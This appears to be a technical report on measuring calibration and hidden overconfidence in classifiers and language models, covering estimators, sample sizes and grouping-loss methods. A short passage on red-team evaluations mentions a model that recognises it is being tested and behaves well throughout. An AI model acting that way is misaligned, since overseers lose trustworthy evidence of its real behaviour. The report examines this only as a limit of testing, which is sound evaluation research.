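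Equal-width bins cause part of the problem. Modern classifiers give most predictions very high scores, so the top bin holds nearly all the cases and each lower bin holds only a handful. Bins with equal numbers of cases had less bias in every comparison.

Even a good estimator needs a lot of data. In simulations, reliably detecting a calibration error of 2% took more than 10,000 cases, and with fewer than 500 cases the error had to exceed 10% to be detected. A reported ECE of 0.02 from a few hundred questions could therefore come from a perfectly calibrated model or from a noticeably overconfident one.

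Meteorologists had already found a correction for squared gaps. If a bin has n cases and an accuracy of a, they subtract a(1 − a)/(n − 1) from its squared gap. For the 20 answers at 0.9, chance alone produces an average squared gap of 0.0045 over repeated tests. The amount subtracted also averages 0.0045, so the corrected average is zero. Single results can be negative, which is necessary for the average to be right. Kumar and colleagues proved that with this correction, the number of cases needed grows with the square root of the number of bins instead of the number itself.

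Roelofs and colleagues proposed a different method, which starts with one bin and increases the number of equal-size bins as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. It assumes that more confident answers are more often right and that any dip in accuracy is due to chance. This assumption is reasonable for most trained classifiers, and the method did better than the corrected estimate on realistic simulations, though the corrected estimate did better for perfectly calibrated models. But the method fails on the example with 0.91 and 0.99. Accuracy falls as the score rises in that example, so the method would stop at a single bin and report no error.

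With a fixed number of test cases, using more bins reduces cancellation but leaves fewer cases in each bin, which makes the estimates noisier. Futami and Fujisawa (2024) put limits on both effects in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*. With B bins of equal width and n cases, the error from binning is at most (1 + L)/B, where L is the steepest rate at which the observed frequency can change with the score. The error from sampling is on average at most √(2B ln 2/n). Balancing the two limits gives a number of bins proportional to the cube root of n. The limit on total error then shrinks in proportion to one over the cube root of n, so making it ten times smaller takes a thousand times as many cases.

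A rise in the ECE after adding bins can therefore mean either that errors no longer cancel or that noise has increased. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) shows that changing only the number of bins can reverse the ranking of two models.

### Measuring without bins

*Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) replaces bins with weighted averages. At each score, it averages the difference between outcome and score over all cases, giving the most weight to cases with nearby scores. A small change in score, such as from 0.899 to 0.901, therefore can't move a case into a different bin. The width of the averaging window would be another arbitrary choice, so the method sets it automatically. It searches for the width that equals the resulting calibration error, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) explains.

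Smoothing also fixes a defect of the exact ECE that is unrelated to sampling. Suppose half the cases are certain to be positive, half are certain to be negative, and a model gives them all 0.5. Its ECE is zero. If the scores change to 0.51 for the positives and 0.49 for the negatives, they become slightly better, but the ECE rises to 0.49. The two kinds of case no longer share a score, so what was grouping loss now counts as calibration loss. Smooth ECE stays small for both sets of scores, because they are always within 0.01 of perfect calibration.

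That stability makes smooth ECE somewhat less sensitive. In the example with 0.91 and 0.99, it is about 0.045, which is closer to the true 0.08 than the zero from a single bin but still well below it.

Two methods from 2026 are designed to estimate the true error more directly. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, start from the idea that it should be possible to improve a miscalibrated score. They split the test set into five parts, train a recalibration program on four of them, and use the fifth to check its corrections. Their estimate of the ordinary calibration error uses only the direction of each correction. If the program raises a score, the method records the outcome minus the score, and if the program lowers it, the score minus the outcome. The method then averages these numbers and repeats the process with each of the other parts held out.

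In the running example, the program should learn to raise 0.91 and lower 0.99. The answers at each level then contribute 0.99 − 0.91 = 0.08 on average, so the estimate is right. If the program gets a direction wrong, the contribution turns negative. If it has only learned noise from the first four parts, that noise won't repeat in the fifth. The expected result is therefore never above the true error, however poor the program is.

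Berta and colleagues compared this estimator with others on 176 two-class classifiers, using artificial outcomes so they knew the true error. Most methods that fitted and measured on the same cases overestimated the ordinary calibration error in 69 to 98% of trials. Versions of V-ECE overestimated it in 13 to 34%, and the default version typically recovered 84% of the true error. Another model, trained on real outcomes, generated the artificial ones, so the patterns may be rougher or smoother than real miscalibration. The method can also divide the total error into overconfidence and underconfidence. This is useful here because only overconfidence leads people to skip a check they needed.

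Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, use an even simpler calculation. They sort all cases by score, subtract each score from its outcome, multiply each difference by the next one in the list, and average the products. Neighbours have almost the same score but independent luck, so the luck averages out and leaves the squared calibration error. Squaring each difference instead would mix miscalibration with luck. If scores cluster closely around 0.91 and 0.99, as in the running example, the products average 0.08² = 0.0064.

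The ranking method detects errors that alternate many times between too low and too high along the scale. In one example, the model is 0.2 too low and then 0.2 too high, 25 times over, so the true squared error is 0.04. Ten bins would show at most 0.016 of that 0.04, even with unlimited data. With 10,000 cases, the ranking measure averages at least 0.038. In a test on four sentiment classifiers with Amazon reviews, it came closer than binned estimates to a reference value from 50,000 reviews. Always using ten bins worked well for two of the classifiers and inconsistently for the other two.

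Chatterjee and Barber also explain why no method can estimate calibration error accurately for every possible model. A model's scores might all be close to 0.5, with no exact score appearing twice. In one population, each outcome is a fair coin toss and the model is almost perfectly calibrated. In another, each score has a fixed outcome, with no visible pattern, and the squared calibration error is about 0.25. Test sets from the two populations look the same, so any estimator gives the same answer on average for both and must be off by about 0.125 or more for one of them. More data doesn't help, because the scores still never repeat. An analyst can avoid this problem only by assuming that the observed frequency changes reasonably smoothly with the score. That assumption is usually plausible, but the data can't confirm it.

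The expected values of V-ECE and the ranking measure are both at or below the true error, so a high value is good evidence that a model is miscalibrated. Safety arguments usually depend on the model being well calibrated, and a low value is weaker evidence of that.

### They all use the score alone

Suppose an analyst had unlimited data for three of the populations in this report: the scores of 0.91 and 0.99 in one bin, the 100 overconfident answers among 10,000 (with the rest calibrated and in other bins), and the 800 ordinary and 200 unusual cases that all had a score of 0.9. The measures would come out as follows:

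| Measure | 0.91 and 0.99 | 100 among 10,000 | 800 and 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binned ECE | 0 | 0.0015 | 0 |
| Maximum calibration error | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Smooth ECE | 0.045 | 0.0015 | 0 |
| Error that V-ECE estimates | 0.08 | 0.0015 | 0 |
| Ranking measure (square root) | 0.08 | 0.015 | 0 |

The last column is zero throughout, although the model is overconfident by 0.36 on the 200 unusual cases. Like the reliability diagram and the AUROC, all five measures use only scores and outcomes, and a better statistic based on the same data would also miss this overconfidence. The recalibration program in V-ECE is powerful, but it learns from the score alone, and every case here has the same score.

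The middle column shows that removing the bins doesn't remove the weighting. V-ECE and smooth ECE still estimate an average over all cases, so a group that makes up 1% of the cases gets 1% of the weight. Someone worried about very confident answers has to examine them separately, and the main difficulty then is having too few cases.

### How many error-free cases does a high score need?

Suppose a model gives a score of 0.999 to each of n answers, and a test finds no errors among them. If the true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest error rate compatible with the clean result at the 95% level. For small p, this is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

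Doctors know this as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it whenever a report gives a complication rate of zero. They credit the formula to Hanley, who pointed out with Lippman-Hand in a 1983 paper that seeing no events doesn't show that the risk is zero. The usual textbook interval is useless here because its width depends on the observed error rate. With no errors, it shrinks to a single point at zero. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) reviews later work on better intervals in medicine and engineering.

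Supporting an accuracy of 99.9% therefore takes about 3,000 cases without an error. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), which applies the calculation to programs that read amounts and account numbers, puts the exact number at 2,995. One error raises the requirement to about 4,700 cases. A good model can easily fail such a test. If its true error rate is 0.05%, half the rate that 99.9% accuracy allows, it has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 cases without an error.

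All 3,000 cases must come from the top of the scale. *CropCop* reports no wrong predictions with a confidence above 0.999, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many predictions scored that high. In the test of proofs, even if GPT-5.2 had given all 200 of its predictions the top confidence level and been right every time, the result would still be compatible with an error rate of 1.5%.

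Showing that a score is too high takes far less data than confirming that it is accurate. The 100 answers with a score of 0.99 included 16 errors, which leaves no reasonable doubt about overconfidence. Confirming a score of 0.99 would take about 300 answers with no errors.

An average over the top of the scale can hide a bad group just as an average over the whole scale can, so an analyst may want to check groups separately. Checking twenty groups that don't overlap, with 3,000 error-free cases in each, takes 60,000 cases and gives 95% confidence for each group alone. For 95% confidence in all twenty statements at once, a standard approach (the Bonferroni correction) divides the permitted 5% chance of error equally among them. Each group is then allowed a 0.25% chance of error and needs about 6,000 error-free cases, for a total of about 120,000. Rare groups are harder to check, because finding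 3,000 members of a group that makes up 2 in every 1,000 cases means looking through about 1.5 million cases.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies similar arithmetic to tests that try to provoke harmful output from AI models. One widely used set has 520 prompts. If none produces harm, that is strong evidence against a harm rate of 1%. But the same result is 0.77 times as likely at a harm rate of 0.1% as at 0.05%, so it hardly helps distinguish those two rates. Kaur concludes that such benchmarks work for common harms but are orders of magnitude too small for rare catastrophic ones. The same limit applies to very confident errors, which are also rare.

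These numbers are also valid only if the cases are independent. Suppose the 3,000 cases are scans from 300 patients, ten from each, and the model is either right on all ten of a patient's scans or wrong on all ten. The test then contains only 300 independent pieces of evidence, and the upper bound on the error rate is 1% instead of 0.1%. Questions that paraphrase one another cause the same problem. Kaur mentions a more troubling form of dependence, in which a model infers that it is being tested and follows one policy throughout. Thousands of clean results might then reflect a single decision to behave well, and more prompts would add little evidence.

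The bound also applies only to the population that supplied the test cases. Suppose one scan in 1,000 comes from an old machine, and the model is wrong on 46% of those scans and none of the others. Its overall error rate is 0.046%, and it has about a 25% chance of passing a test of 3,000 cases without an error. The bound of 0.1% is correct for that population. Now suppose the hospital takes over a clinic where old machines are common, so that they produce 5% of all scans. With the same model and the same scores, the error rate rises fiftyfold to 2.3%.

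## How can hidden overconfidence be found when the affected cases are unknown?

A hospital that suspects a model is overconfident on scans from its old machines can compare the model's accuracy on those scans with its accuracy on the rest. Often nobody knows which cases to check, and the records may not show which machine made a scan. The analyst then has to search the inputs for cases on which the model is right less often than its scores imply. One automated method divides cases with similar scores into regions and compares the model's accuracy across them, and another averages the model's errors over similar inputs.

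### Splitting a score bin into regions

*Beyond calibration* introduced the first method as a way to estimate grouping loss, the spread of true probabilities among cases with the same score. Nobody can observe the true probability of a single case, but counting right answers gives its average over a set of cases. The method looks for sets with different averages:

1. Sort the labelled cases into 15 bins by score, and divide them into two halves with the same distribution of scores.
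2. In each bin, fit a decision tree to the first half. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about a case's features, such as whether some measurement exceeds 0.4. A program picks the questions that best separate right answers from wrong ones, and each path through them defines a region. For a neural network, the features are the numbers in its next-to-last layer, which summarise the input.
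3. Put the second half through the same questions and compute the accuracy in each region.
4. In each bin, take the squared difference between each region's accuracy and the whole bin's accuracy, and average these with larger regions counting for more.
5. Subtract corrections for sampling noise and for binning.

Suppose the second half contains the 1,000 answers scored 0.9, of which 800 are ordinary (true probability of being correct 0.99) and 200 are unusual (0.54). If the tree separates the two kinds perfectly, step 4 gives 0.8 × 0.09² + 0.2 × 0.36² = 0.0324, which is the whole grouping loss.

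The second half is needed because a tree can always be split on some feature that happens to separate right answers from wrong ones in the cases used to fit it. Berta and colleagues hold out data in V-ECE for the same reason.

Even with fresh cases, the regions' measured accuracies vary by chance. Suppose every case has a true probability of 0.9, so there is no grouping loss, and the tree makes 33 regions of about 30 cases each. Step 4 will still give about 0.003 on average. The correction estimates this amount from the size and accuracy of each region. Meteorologists correct squared calibration gaps in a similar way.

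The binning correction removes differences in accuracy that the model's own scores already capture. If a bin from 0.9 to 1 contains equal numbers of calibrated scores of 0.91 and 0.99, a tree that separates them will find that each group's accuracy is 0.04 away from the bin's average of 0.95, a squared difference of 0.0016. To correct for this, the analyst fits a smooth curve of accuracy against score and subtracts the curve's variance within each bin.

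### Why the estimate is only a lower bound

Real trees seldom separate two kinds of case perfectly. Suppose the tree produces these regions instead:

| Region | Ordinary cases | Unusual cases | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 50 | 720 | 0.96 |
| B | 100 | 150 | 180 | 0.72 |

Step 4 now gives 0.75 × 0.06² + 0.25 × 0.18² = 0.0108, a third of the true grouping loss. The other two thirds come from differences within the regions, where ordinary and unusual cases are still averaged together. Smaller regions could reveal more of the loss, but they contain fewer cases. In simulations with a known grouping loss, the corrected estimate was close to the true value with about a dozen cases per region, while the uncorrected estimate was much too high.

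Because the spread inside a region can't be negative, the differences between regions give a lower bound on the full grouping loss, apart from sampling error. A high estimate is therefore good evidence of hidden errors, but a low one could mean either that there are none or that the tree's splits missed them. Ruling out hidden errors would require an upper bound, which *Beyond calibration* leaves to future work.

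Hidden errors also don't always affect decisions. If a hospital acts on every answer with at least a 50% chance of being right, it makes the right choice in both ordinary and unusual cases, despite their shared score of 0.9. If it requires 80%, it wrongly acts on all 200 unusual cases. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) uses grouping loss to calculate the minimum harm to such decisions. This minimum is zero until the grouping loss at a score passes a threshold, then rises in proportion to the amount above it.

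### What the trees found

In 2022, *Beyond calibration* applied the method to 15 networks trained on ImageNet photographs. On ImageNet-R, the collection of paintings, toys and other renditions, the estimated grouping loss ranged from 0.003 to 0.036. Isotonic recalibration removed nearly all the calibration loss but changed none of these estimates by more than 0.003. Accuracy was a poor guide to grouping loss, as two networks that were right on 29% and 30% of the images had estimates of 0.036 and 0.019.

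A larger set of 27 networks included ConvNeXt Large. Its results before recalibration show how the problem depends on the images:

| Test images | Accuracy | Calibration loss | Grouping loss (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 84% | 0.015 | 0.002 |
| Photographs with heavy artificial snow | 44% | 0.002 | 0.030 |
| Photographs with a random mix of 19 corruptions | 40% | 0.002 | 0.016 |
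| ImageNet-R | 35% | 0.029 | 0.055 |

Snow reduced the calibration loss from 0.015 to 0.002 but increased the estimated grouping loss fifteenfold, so an engineer who monitored only calibration would conclude that the scores had improved. The estimated grouping loss was lower for the mixed corruptions than for snow alone, possibly because different corruptions cause errors in opposite directions that cancel within a region.

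On ordinary photographs, no network had an estimated grouping loss above 0.003. *Beyond calibration* suggests that grouping loss is larger when the inputs differ from the training data, and its test of BART, a text classifier, supports this. The test used a published version of BART trained on questions from five topics. The researchers gave it a question and a statement such as "This text is about Science & Mathematics" and recorded its confidence that the statement was true. On new questions from the same five topics, the estimated grouping loss was 0.000. On five unseen topics, it was 0.015 both before and after recalibration, so a test limited to familiar topics would have missed the problem.

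People can sometimes see what the cases in a region have in common. On ImageNet-R, the regions seemed to reflect how realistic an image was or what kind of rendition it was. At similar scores, the networks were right more often than average on sketches and less often on embroidery, cartoons and tattoos.

In *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) applied the method to language models. They asked LLaMA and Mistral models about people's birth dates, the founders of companies and the composers of songs, with about 10,000 questions of each type. The trees split the questions using the models' internal representations. The resulting groups varied more than groups based on how well known the subject was. They also included underconfident groups that grouping by popularity didn't reveal.

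For one Mistral model's answers about composers, isotonic recalibration cut the calibration loss by 95%, but the estimated grouping loss rose by a fifth. Chen and colleagues then used a tree to divide the answers into eight regions and recalibrated each separately. The estimated grouping loss fell to zero, and the Brier score improved by a further 6%. The zero is weaker evidence than it appears, because they used the same kind of tree to choose the regions and to estimate the remaining grouping loss. The method also had no advantage on open-ended questions.

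### Averaging errors over similar inputs

*Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) estimates the model's error at every input instead of comparing regions within each bin. It defines this error, called the miscalibration field, as the true probability minus the score, Q − S. The field is negative where the model is overconfident. In the running example, it is +0.09 for the ordinary cases and −0.36 for the unusual ones.

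A single answer is weak evidence of how miscalibrated a model is on similar inputs. At a score of 0.9, the outcome minus the score is 0.1 for a right answer and −0.9 for a wrong one, whatever the true probability was. Averaging over similar inputs reduces this noise, but the result depends on which inputs count as similar. Suppose every group of similar inputs contains four ordinary cases for each unusual one, and the model is underconfident by 0.09 on the ordinary cases and overconfident by 0.36 on the unusual ones. The errors then cancel (0.8 × 0.09 − 0.2 × 0.36 = 0). The method therefore has to learn a measure of similarity that separates overconfident cases from underconfident ones.

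The method starts from the language model's internal representation of each question, which is a long list of numbers. A small neural network converts this list into 128 coordinates. To estimate the field at an input, the method takes a weighted average of the outcome minus the score over the training cases. A case at distance d from the input gets a weight of exp(−d²/σ²), so closer cases count more, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.

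Training adjusts the small network to maximize the average square of these local estimates. In the example, this average is 0 when the neighbourhoods are mixed and 0.0324 when they are fully separated. The second value equals the grouping loss because the example is calibrated. For a miscalibrated model, the target is the calibration loss plus the grouping loss.

The network can exploit this objective by putting each case in its own neighbourhood, so that each local estimate is just that case's outcome minus its score. The average square is then 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09, almost three times the best result without this exploit, and nearly all of the difference comes from chance. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore add a penalty whenever the total weight of a case's neighbours falls below 20. Some noise remains. With 20 equally weighted neighbours at a true probability of 0.9, chance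 typically moves the average by about 0.07. They choose σ and the penalty strength by adding the estimated field to the scores on separate validation data and keeping the settings that give the lowest Brier score.

The first tests of the method used artificial data with a known field. In one dataset, predictions were overconfident in one cluster of inputs, underconfident in another and calibrated in a third. The overall reliability diagram looked nearly perfect, but the estimated field had a correlation of 0.95 with the true one. In a second set of tests, the error rose and fell in waves across the inputs. The settings chosen on validation data were usually close to the best available, but faint errors were still easy to miss. For the weakest errors, the chosen settings gave correlations 0.41 and 0.56 below the best at two of the five wave frequencies.

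### Results for twelve language models

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar then studied 12 models from the Qwen, Ministral, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. All were base models, which have learned to continue text but haven't had the later training that makes a chat assistant. Three of the four datasets contained multiple-choice questions, including one set from medical exams. The fourth, HH-RLHF, contained pairs of AI responses, and the models had to predict which one a person had preferred.

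For each of the 48 combinations of model and dataset, they marked test cases as overconfident if the estimated field was below −0.05 and underconfident if it was above 0.05. They measured smooth ECE in each region, took the higher value, and subtracted the smooth ECE of the whole test set. A large difference means the error is much higher than the overall figure in a region the method can identify without seeing the test outcomes.

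The difference was at least 0.06 in 18 of the 48 combinations, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar report that the worst region held an average of 41% of the test cases in those 18. In their table of individual combinations, however, the average for combinations above the same threshold is about 26%. Either figure is a large part of the test set. The biggest difference was 0.135, for Qwen3-8B on HH-RLHF. In 13 combinations the difference was 0.005 or less, so hidden regions of this kind are common but not universal.

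One of the 18 results deserves little trust. For the smallest Gemma model on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 exam questions, the difference was 0.110, but the worst region held only 0.7% of the test cases. Only a tenth of the questions were reserved for testing, so that region contained about eight, and calibration error tends to look too high in such a small sample.

The estimated field can also correct scores, lowering them where the model seems overconfident and raising them where it seems underconfident. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar compared this local correction with isotonic regression and temperature scaling. Those two methods improved calibration overall, but had inconsistent effects in the discovered regions and often made well-calibrated cases worse. The local correction reduced the error in both overconfident and underconfident regions without harming the well-calibrated cases.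 Its advantage over isotonic regression in the worst region grew with the variation in the field, as expected from the algebra of grouping loss. However, the comparison favours the local method because the same field defines the regions and determines the corrections.

In several model families, the field varied more in larger models. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest that larger models may improve unevenly, so that their confidence matches their accuracy in some areas but not in others. The evidence for a trend is weak because each family has only three sizes. The excess error in the worst region also doesn't increase consistently with model size. On HH-RLHF, it rose from 0.083 to 0.101 to 0.132 across the three Qwen models, but rose from 0.011 to 0.106 and then fell to 0.002 across the three Llama models.

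### Regions that look bad by chance

Anyone who searches enough groups will find some that look bad. Suppose a model is right with probability 0.9 on every case, and an analyst checks 100 separate groups of 30 cases. The groups will average about three errors each, but two or three of them will probably have seven or more. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018), which describes a program that searches for groups with high error, warns that even a small dataset can contain an overwhelming number of groups that appear problematic, many of them only by chance.

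The main defence against chance findings is to search in one part of the data and test in another. *SubROC* (2025), another search program, compares each group it finds with 1,000 random groups from the test data that have the same size and balance of outcomes. If few of the random groups look as bad, chance is an unlikely explanation. The program then adjusts for the number of groups tested, by default limiting the expected share of false alarms among the groups it reports.

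Corrections need the same separation, because a search that fits noise can leave the scores worse calibrated than no search. Yang, Zhan and Gan (2023), in *Beyond Probability Partitions*, trained a program to divide images into groups and fitted a temperature for each group. For all nine networks they tried, the ECE was higher when they learned the groups and temperatures from the same data than when they used separate data. For one ImageNet network, it was 0.036 with the same data, 0.017 with separate data, and 0.018 with ordinary temperature scaling, which uses no groups.

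Kobalczyk and van der Schaar ran a more demanding check on six of their 48 combinations. They shuffled the outcomes in the training and validation data, which destroyed any real link between inputs and errors, and repeated the procedure 20 times for each combination. In three of the six, the worst region found after shuffling was no worse than the test set as a whole. For Qwen3-8B on HH-RLHF, the error in the worst region exceeded the overall error by an average of 0.063 after shuffling, compared with 0.135 for the real data. In all six combinations, this difference was well above the shuffled result when the real data were used.

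These results are strong evidence that the regions in those six combinations are real. They also show that 0.06 is a weak threshold, because shuffled data could pass it in at least one case. The other 42 combinations had no such check, so some of the 18 may be included partly by chance.

The regions were fairly stable when the researchers repeated the training from different random starting points. The fields from different runs had correlations of 0.81 to 0.98, and gave the same direction of error for 79 to 91% of test cases. That is stable enough to establish that a model has a hidden problem, but less reassuring for a single patient, since two runs could differ on whether the model was overconfident or underconfident.

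### Regions without a clear description

An engineer who learns that a model is overconfident on scans from old machines can collect more of those scans or warn the doctors. If the overconfident region is instead defined by 128 learned coordinates, the engineer can't tell which scans to collect or what to warn the doctors about. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found that their regions on MMLU-Pro contained questions from different subjects, so subject labels alone couldn't describe them.

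Asking people to describe the kind of case a model gets wrong is unreliable. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 people 40 groups of photographs that two discovery programs had selected because a model often made mistakes on them. The participants described what the photographs in each group had in common, and the researchers tested the model on new photographs that fitted the descriptions. People identified real weaknesses more often from these groups than from random errors, but different people often described the same group differently. Descriptions that fitted more of the photographs in a group were no more likely to identify a real weakness.

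Johnson and colleagues give the example of a car company whose model seems to miss stop signs in snow. A program might have collected only the snowy photographs on which the model failed, even though the model handles most other snowy scenes well. The company could then delay its launch in snowy regions unnecessarily. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) therefore treats discovered groups as hypotheses, to be tested on all the examples that fit the description. Both papers concern accuracy, but testing for overconfidence also requires comparing accuracy on the new examples with the model's confidence scores.

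### What an automatic search can miss

Both methods depend on a numerical representation of the input. If the model's internal numbers don't distinguish scans from old and new machines, no tree or similarity measure based on them can separate those scans. Outside researchers usually can't read these numbers in commercial models, so Chen and colleagues chose open models.

The language model results also cover a narrow range of uses. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar chose base models because their scores are more spread out, and earlier work had found that later training can make calibration worse. The regions could be different in a chat assistant. Their method also only handles outcomes with two values, such as right or wrong. A long medical answer can be right about the diagnosis but wrong about the dose, and they leave open-ended answers to future work.

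Rare groups are the hardest to find. A group that makes up 1% of cases and has true probabilities 0.36 below the average for its score adds only about 0.0013 to the grouping loss. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the estimates for the 27 networks ranged from −0.007 to 0.003 (the corrections can push an estimate below zero), so such a group could easily go unnoticed. Neither method gives more weight to cases where a mistake would cause more harm. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar warn that their method may miss failures on groups with little labelled data. If a hospital has reason to worry about a rare condition, it will learn more by collecting cases of that condition and testing the model on them.

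## What do tests of language models show beneath the average?

Automatic searches can find groups of overconfident answers that nobody thought to check, but these groups are often hard to describe. Researchers can also choose a known feature, such as a question's difficulty or subject, and compare confidence with accuracy as it varies. Many models are overconfident on almost everything, and their overall calibration figures show this. The more worrying models have good overall figures but are still far too confident about some recognisable group of questions.

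### Models that are overconfident on average

Some models give nearly the same confidence for every answer. Matta and colleagues found that the confidence percentages from their 30-billion-parameter Qwen model clustered near 100%, whether the answers were right or wrong. They also asked the model whether its own answer was true and compared the probabilities of "True" and "False". These scores clustered in the same way, and their AUROC was only 0.596.

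Scores like these don't behave like probabilities. If a model gives several incompatible answers to the same question, its confidences in them should add up to at most one. Matta and colleagues sampled answers to each question and added up the model's confidences in all the different ones. When the model stated its confidence as a percentage, the total differed from one by about five on average, as it would if the model were nearly certain of each of six incompatible answers.

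A better average can also mislead in comparisons between two versions of a model. Matta and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-70B with a version trained further on human feedback, this time measuring confidence by agreement among sampled answers. Calibration error fell from 0.365 to 0.325, but the AUROC fell from 0.591 to 0.498, which is no better than chance. The comparison used only 200 questions per task, so the size of the change is uncertain.

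*Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (Okutomi, 2026) reports a small test in which stated confidence was also misleading. GPT-4.1-mini answered yes or no to 532 factual items in 11 subjects. It was right on 64% of the items, but on another 21% it was wrong with a stated confidence of at least 0.8. These confident errors made up more than half of its mistakes.

Okutomi also tested whether confident errors are fragile, in which case rewording a question might expose them. He added small random changes to the inputs of three open models and measured how far their internal numbers moved. They moved about equally far whether GPT-4.1-mini's confident answer to the same item had been right or wrong. This is weak evidence about GPT-4.1-mini, because the measurements came from other models, but it fits the earlier observation that a model can repeat the same wrong answer every time.

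More capable models have had the same problem. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don’t Know?*, gave five models 300 questions from Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on real events. The outcomes came after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have memorised them. All five were overconfident, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, two of the leading models of late 2025. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, a 2026 model, was also badly overconfident about the conjectures Khaitan and colleagues had it choose.

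Models that read medical images are overconfident on average too. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models with 2 to 38 billion parameters on questions about X-rays and other scans. Confidence, measured by agreement among 20 sampled answers, exceeded accuracy by 19 to 34 percentage points. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, had a mean confidence of 94% but was right 61% of the time. Larger models were not consistently better calibrated.

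Recalibration can give such a model good average calibration without making it easier to tell which answers are wrong. For the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, Platt scaling cut the ECE of stated confidence on open-ended questions from 0.419 to 0.042. With bins containing equal numbers of answers, the error fell only to 0.100, which could be remaining miscalibration or noise. But Platt scaling preserves the order of the scores, so the AUROC for one of these models, InternVL3-8B, stayed at 0.614.

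Byun and colleagues then added a second signal, based on how a model's output changes when someone alters the image. An answer that doesn't depend on the image is more likely to be a guess. Adding this signal raised the AUROC of InternVL3-8B's stated confidence on open-ended questions to 0.742, so some of the errors behind the recalibrated scores were predictable. The signal helped much less on yes-or-no questions and slightly hurt one model.

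In *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) looked for predictable errors in four open language models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. They used each model's internal numbers to predict whether its answers were right, then replaced those predictions with ones that depended only on the model's original score and kept its order. On a set of yes-or-no questions, this made the Brier score worse by 0.012 to 0.017 for all four models. On science exam questions, the loss was clear for only one model. A model's internal numbers therefore often contain information about its mistakes that the score leaves out.

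### Hard and easy questions

In most calibration tests, nobody knows the true probability that an answer is right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with a test called LifeEval. A model receives an American's sex and an age the person has already reached. It guesses the person's age at death and gives its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The researchers calculate the true probability from US life tables.

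The width of the range controls the difficulty without changing anything else about the question. The model can also see the width, so it has the information it needs to adjust its confidence. Pooled over 11 models, the results for the narrowest and widest ranges were as follows:

| Range | Mean confidence | Mean true probability | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% | +24.6 points |
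| Within 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% | −11.5 points |

These errors can offset each other. If 32% of a test's questions had the narrow range and 68% had the wide one, the mean confidence and the mean true probability would both be about 66%. The ECE would still reveal these errors unless a model gave both kinds of question similar scores.

To measure how well confidence follows difficulty, Michael and colleagues calculated how fast overconfidence grows as questions get harder. They defined difficulty as one minus the probability that the best possible guess is right. A slope of 0 means that confidence falls as much as it should, and a slope of 1 means that it doesn't respond at all. Three models show the range:

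| Model | Mean confidence | Mean true probability | ECE | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 79.8% | 53.0% | 0.267 | 0.996 |
| GPT-o3 | 54.1% | 54.2% | 0.029 | 0.189 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.4% | 53.8% | 0.025 | 0.092 |

Claude Haiku 3 gave almost the same confidence whatever the range, but its average calibration was so poor that nobody would have trusted it. GPT-o3's average calibration was nearly perfect, yet it tended to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, though these hidden errors were fairly small. Stated confidence matched the true probability much more closely in the five models marketed as reasoning models than in the other six, with an average correlation of 0.94 compared with 0.48.

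Memory may explain part of that success, because the life tables are public. Michael and colleagues used another model to check whether answers relied on specific values from the tables, and it found strong evidence of this in about 71% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers and 50% of GPT-o3's. Among GPT-o3's answers without any signs of memorised values, the slope was 0.412 instead of 0.189, but there were only 36 such answers. The general pattern of overconfidence on hard questions remained after the researchers excluded every answer with those signs.

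Psychologists have studied the same pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. It can arise without a psychological cause, because any score that reflects only part of a question's difficulty tends to be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. This happens even if the score is perfectly calibrated overall, as in the 800/200 example. LifeEval is useful because the researchers set the difficulty before seeing which questions the models got wrong.

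The same study used five other question sets. The table gives mean confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points, for three of the models:

| Questions | Number | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 173 | −16 | −14 | −22 |
| Science | 995 | −5 | −5 | −15 |
| True or false | 2,503 | +8 | +8 | −3 |
| Logic puzzles | 86 | +26 | +50 | −15 |
| Judging supplied answers, about half of them false | 1,790 | +44 | +24 | +2 |

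Claude Sonnet 4 was underconfident about reading and overconfident about logic. On a test with 62 reading questions for every 38 logic puzzles, its mean confidence would match its accuracy almost exactly. The logic puzzles resemble planning a schedule with many constraints, so someone who used the model for that would be relying on a confidence figure that is 26 points too high for that kind of work. There were only 86 logic puzzles, but chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that large.

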